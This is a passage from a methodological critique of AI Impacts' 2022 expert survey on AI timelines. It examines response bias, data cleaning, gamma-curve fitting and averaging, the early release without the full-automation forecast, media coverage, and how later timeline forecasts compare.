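| Industry researchers | 61% | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants |
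| People in Asia | 84% | Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others |

The base rate is the response rate among everyone contacted, so a figure of 61% means that roughly 9% of industry researchers responded, compared with 15% overall. The figures for industry researchers and women are slightly uncertain. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues instead wrote that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which would put their response rate at about 65% of the base rate.

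In the abstract of the journal article, Grace and colleagues write that most groups responded "at similar rates". This is generous, given that industry researchers and highly cited researchers, two groups of obvious interest, were more than 30% less likely to respond than average. Their argument that these gaps had little effect on the results is more convincing. For example, if 20% of the people contacted had at least 1,000 citations, they would make up only about 14% of respondents. Weighting them back up to 20% would change the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance by about 0.1 percentage points.

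The regional gap could matter slightly more for dates. If 40% of the people contacted were in Asia, people there would make up about 34% of respondents. Correcting for this difference would make the average HLMI date roughly 0.7 years earlier, assuming that people in Asia had mostly studied there.

There is also a little evidence from the 2022 data. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Grace (2023), one reader reported checking the public dataset and finding no clear relationship between how long respondents had worked in their research area and the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome. If that is right, having too many newcomers or veterans among the respondents would not have changed the results much. The analysis was informal and covered only people who answered, so it gives no direct information about those who did not.

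All these comparisons could miss a difference in response rates between concerned and unconcerned researchers. Suppose that 32% of researchers were concerned in every group, whether junior or senior, academic or industrial, and that concerned people in every group were twice as likely to respond as the others. Respondents and non-respondents would then match on every demographic measure, yet 48% of respondents would be concerned.

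A demographic comparison is a good test for bias in opinions only if demographics predict opinions fairly well, and in 2023 most of them did not. This makes the gaps in the table less worrying, since having too few industry researchers would bias the results little if they think much like everyone else. But it also means that even a perfect demographic match would be weak evidence that respondents and non-respondents had the same opinions.

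A better check would measure the opinions of people who did not choose to take the survey. One commenter on Grace's post suggested adding a couple of questions to the registration form for a large conference, although getting the organisers to agree would be difficult. AI Impacts could also take a small random sample of non-respondents, contact them repeatedly, offer them a much larger payment and ask them a single question. With 200 answers, it could estimate the share of non-respondents who are concerned to within about seven percentage points, provided nearly everyone in the sample replied.

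## Cleaning, aggregation and the August 2022 release

Participants typed their answers to the timing questions into text boxes, so AI Impacts had to clean them before calculating anything, as Grace and colleagues describe in the appendix to their journal article. The team removed stray symbols such as percent signs and read "<20" as 20. They treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2022, so 2033 became 11. This rule would have turned a genuine answer of 2,500 years into 478, but answers that remote hardly affect a forecast for this century.

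The researchers also discarded some answers. A complete answer to a timing question consisted of three year-probability pairs. They applied the filters to 5,218 answers from 711 people.

| Reason for discarding | Answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Probability fell as time passed | 92 | 38 |
| Probabilities added up to 100%, and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 | 16 |
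| No numerical probability | 6 | not stated |
| No numerical year | 15 | not stated |
| Incomplete | 79 | 36 |

Together these come to 219 answers, or about 4%.

The first rule follows from logic, because the probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. Someone who answers 50% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 20% within 40 has probably divided 100% among three periods. The second rule requires more judgement, because an answer of 20%, 30% and 50% also adds up to 100% but could well be what the person meant. Grace and colleagues dropped such answers only when the same person had clearly misunderstood another question.

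This probably let some misreadings through. If the person who wrote 20%, 30% and 50% was dividing up 100%, their real view was 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 100% within 40, which is much less sceptical than their answer looks at face value. Mistakes like this would make the fixed-years forecasts too late, and those forecasts were indeed later than the ones from the other framing. But the rule caught only 16 people, so undetected cases are unlikely to explain much of the 17-year gap between the two framings.

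Some people answered "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with a very large number, because discarding them would have removed some of the most sceptical participants. The appendix is inconsistent about the number used in 2022, giving it as 100 million years in one passage and as the longest time any other participant gave in another. Grace and colleagues report that the exact value did not affect the results.

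### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

Three points do not give a probability for every year, and people in the two framings supplied different kinds of points. AI Impacts therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right, which suits waiting times. Two numbers determine the curve: its shape, and a scale that stretches it along the time axis. With a shape of 2, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

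F(t) = 1 − (1 + t / scale) × e^(−t / scale).

If a respondent answers roughly 10.6, 33.6 and 77.8 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, a gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 20 fits all three answers. At 33.6 years, for example, the cumulative probability is 1 − 2.68 × e^(−1.68) = 0.50.

A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, so AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest total squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report on AI Impacts' website, examined how well this worked on the 2023 data. One participant had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This difference of about ten percentage points is small in terms of squared error, but it reduces the chance that the event has still not happened by then from one in ten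 to about one in 5,000.

Adamczewski found that the gamma distribution fit more than 15% of the answers he examined extremely poorly. He then tried a measure of error that penalises large misses more heavily, several other standard families of curves, and curves of his own design that pass through all three points. None of these changed the aggregate forecast much, so the gamma distribution seems to be a harmless choice for estimating it.

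### Averaging the curves

To get the aggregate forecast, AI Impacts averaged everyone's curves with equal weight:

average probability by year t = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The headline date is when this average reaches 50%. That date can be far from the average of respondents' own 50% dates.

For example, take the person above, whose 50% date is 33.6 years away, and a second person whose curve has shape 2 and scale 5, with a 50% date of 8.4 years. At 21 years, midway between those dates, the first person's probability is 28% and the second's is 92%, so the average is already 60%. The average reaches 50% after about 15.6 years, when the first person's probability is 18% and the second's is 82%.

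If a third person answers "never", their probability is zero in every year, so the other two people's probabilities must add up to 150% for the average to reach 50%. That takes about 34 years. The analyst can code "never" as ten thousand years or 100 million years without changing the result, because the probability within the next century is practically zero either way.

The 2022 HLMI forecast includes 461 people, so no single respondent can change the average probability for any year by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Averaging dates would give extreme answers far more influence. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

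A reasonable alternative is to take the median probability for each year. If three people give probabilities of 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% but the median is 10%. Adamczewski found that this choice changes the overall curve a good deal. The median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early dates and higher ones for late dates, so the forecast looks more certain. He prefers the median, mainly for convenience, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

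He is more confident in another change, combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. His combined forecast from the 2023 data gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' HLMI forecast from that year's data reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Most of the 26-year difference in the 50% date must come from including FAOL, because the two methods give very similar 50% dates when he applies them to either question alone.

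The questions differ in wording and context, and a combined date may not describe anyone's view of either, so there is a case for keeping them separate. But Adamczewski is right that people will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and reporting only HLMI means choosing the earlier date.

He analysed only the 2023 answers, but his conclusions probably apply to the 2022 survey too, because AI Impacts used nearly the same questions and the same kind of curve in both years. A combined 50% date for 2022 would fall between the HLMI date of 2060 and the FAOL date of 2164.

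Adamczewski also had to write new software, because the earlier analyses relied on notebooks whose code had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. His version is open source, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends both the report and the code.

### The release

AI Impacts stopped accepting responses on 3 August 2022 and gave its results page the same date. Grace's blog post followed on 4 August. Both appeared on the group's main website.

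The later wiki version gives 4 August 2022 as its publication date, although the wiki had not launched by then. Stewart and Grace (2022) wrote on 22 December that the wiki would launch soon and that AI Impacts intended it to replace the existing pages. The original results page now directs readers to the wiki.

AI Impacts published the results quickly, with a notice at the top of the page warning that they were preliminary and had "a higher than usual chance of inaccuracy". Grace wrote in her post that her cover image probably showed a bootstrap confidence interval, which estimates how much an average could vary from sample to sample, but she couldn't check because everyone who could confirm it had gone to bed.

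The AI Impacts page included the HLMI forecast and the answers on the value of HLMI, the intelligence explosion, extinction and AI safety research. The group also released the questionnaire and an anonymised dataset, so others could check the results straight away. It had not yet analysed the FAOL answers, and the page did not give forecasts for particular jobs or for the 32 tasks, or explain how AI Impacts had cleaned the data.

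By May 2023, AI Impacts had added the cleaning rules, the answers about the causes of AI progress and some of the job forecasts to the wiki, but not the FAOL aggregate. Grace and colleagues included it in their January 2024 preprint, 17 months after the release.

Releasing early was defensible given the warning and the public data. But omitting FAOL was more serious than an ordinary gap, because those answers would have changed the impression the headline gave.

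### The 2059 headline

Grace's post began with the forecast of 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. She wrote that this timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016, although the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

That small change later shrank. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues give the 2022 date as 2060 and attribute the revision to small code changes and better data cleaning. The actual revision may be less than a year, since they still describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years. Still, a difference of one or two years between surveys is no larger than the effect of these changes to the analysis, and is too small to show that opinion had changed.

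The journal article gives these dates for all three editions:

| Forecast | 2016 ESPAI | 2022 ESPAI | 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Three of the four dates moved later between 2016 and 2022, while the headline date moved one year earlier. The FAOL figures are less precise, with 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the 26-year delay may be partly noise. However, Grace and colleagues also report that, of the predictions for 18 narrower tasks, 15 moved later than in 2016 and three moved earlier. The 2022 survey therefore gives little support to the idea that researchers had come to expect AI sooner overall.

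### How the figures travelled

AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the survey on its wiki, and five of them are New York Times pieces. One of the five, by David Wallace-Wells, is headlined "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". The headline fits the views of the 48% of participants who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but not the 25% who gave it no chance. AI Impacts also did not select participants based on whether they were building the most advanced systems.

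The headline of a Fortune article that linked to Grace's post said that concern about "extremely bad" AI risks was growing. The survey's mean probability of an extremely bad outcome supports this, having risen from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, but the median stayed at 5%.

The extinction results are the easiest to misreport. Only 162 people answered the question about extinction through loss of control, so it would be wrong to attribute its 10% median to "more than 700 researchers".

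Academic articles also tend to report the HLMI date rather than the FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported a date for either. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small and concerns the next edition of the survey, whose preprint reported both dates in its abstract. The August 2022 release included no FAOL forecast.

### Later forecasts

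The 2022 forecast soon went out of date. In October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress, participants in the 2023 ESPAI gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Among people who had estimated numbers of years, Grace and colleagues found a drop of about 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). This is much stronger evidence of a change in opinion than the one-year difference between 2016 and 2022. The journal article, published in October 2025, contains no ESPAI forecast newer than the one from 2023.

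Most of the more recent forecasts from other groups give much earlier dates, although their participants and definitions differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. It compares them to junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so they are a poor match for conference authors in general.

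The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a broader panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. They may still have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and concluded that AI experts had underestimated its speed, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

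The earliest dates come from forecasters who study AI timelines closely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is narrower than HLMI, which covers every task.
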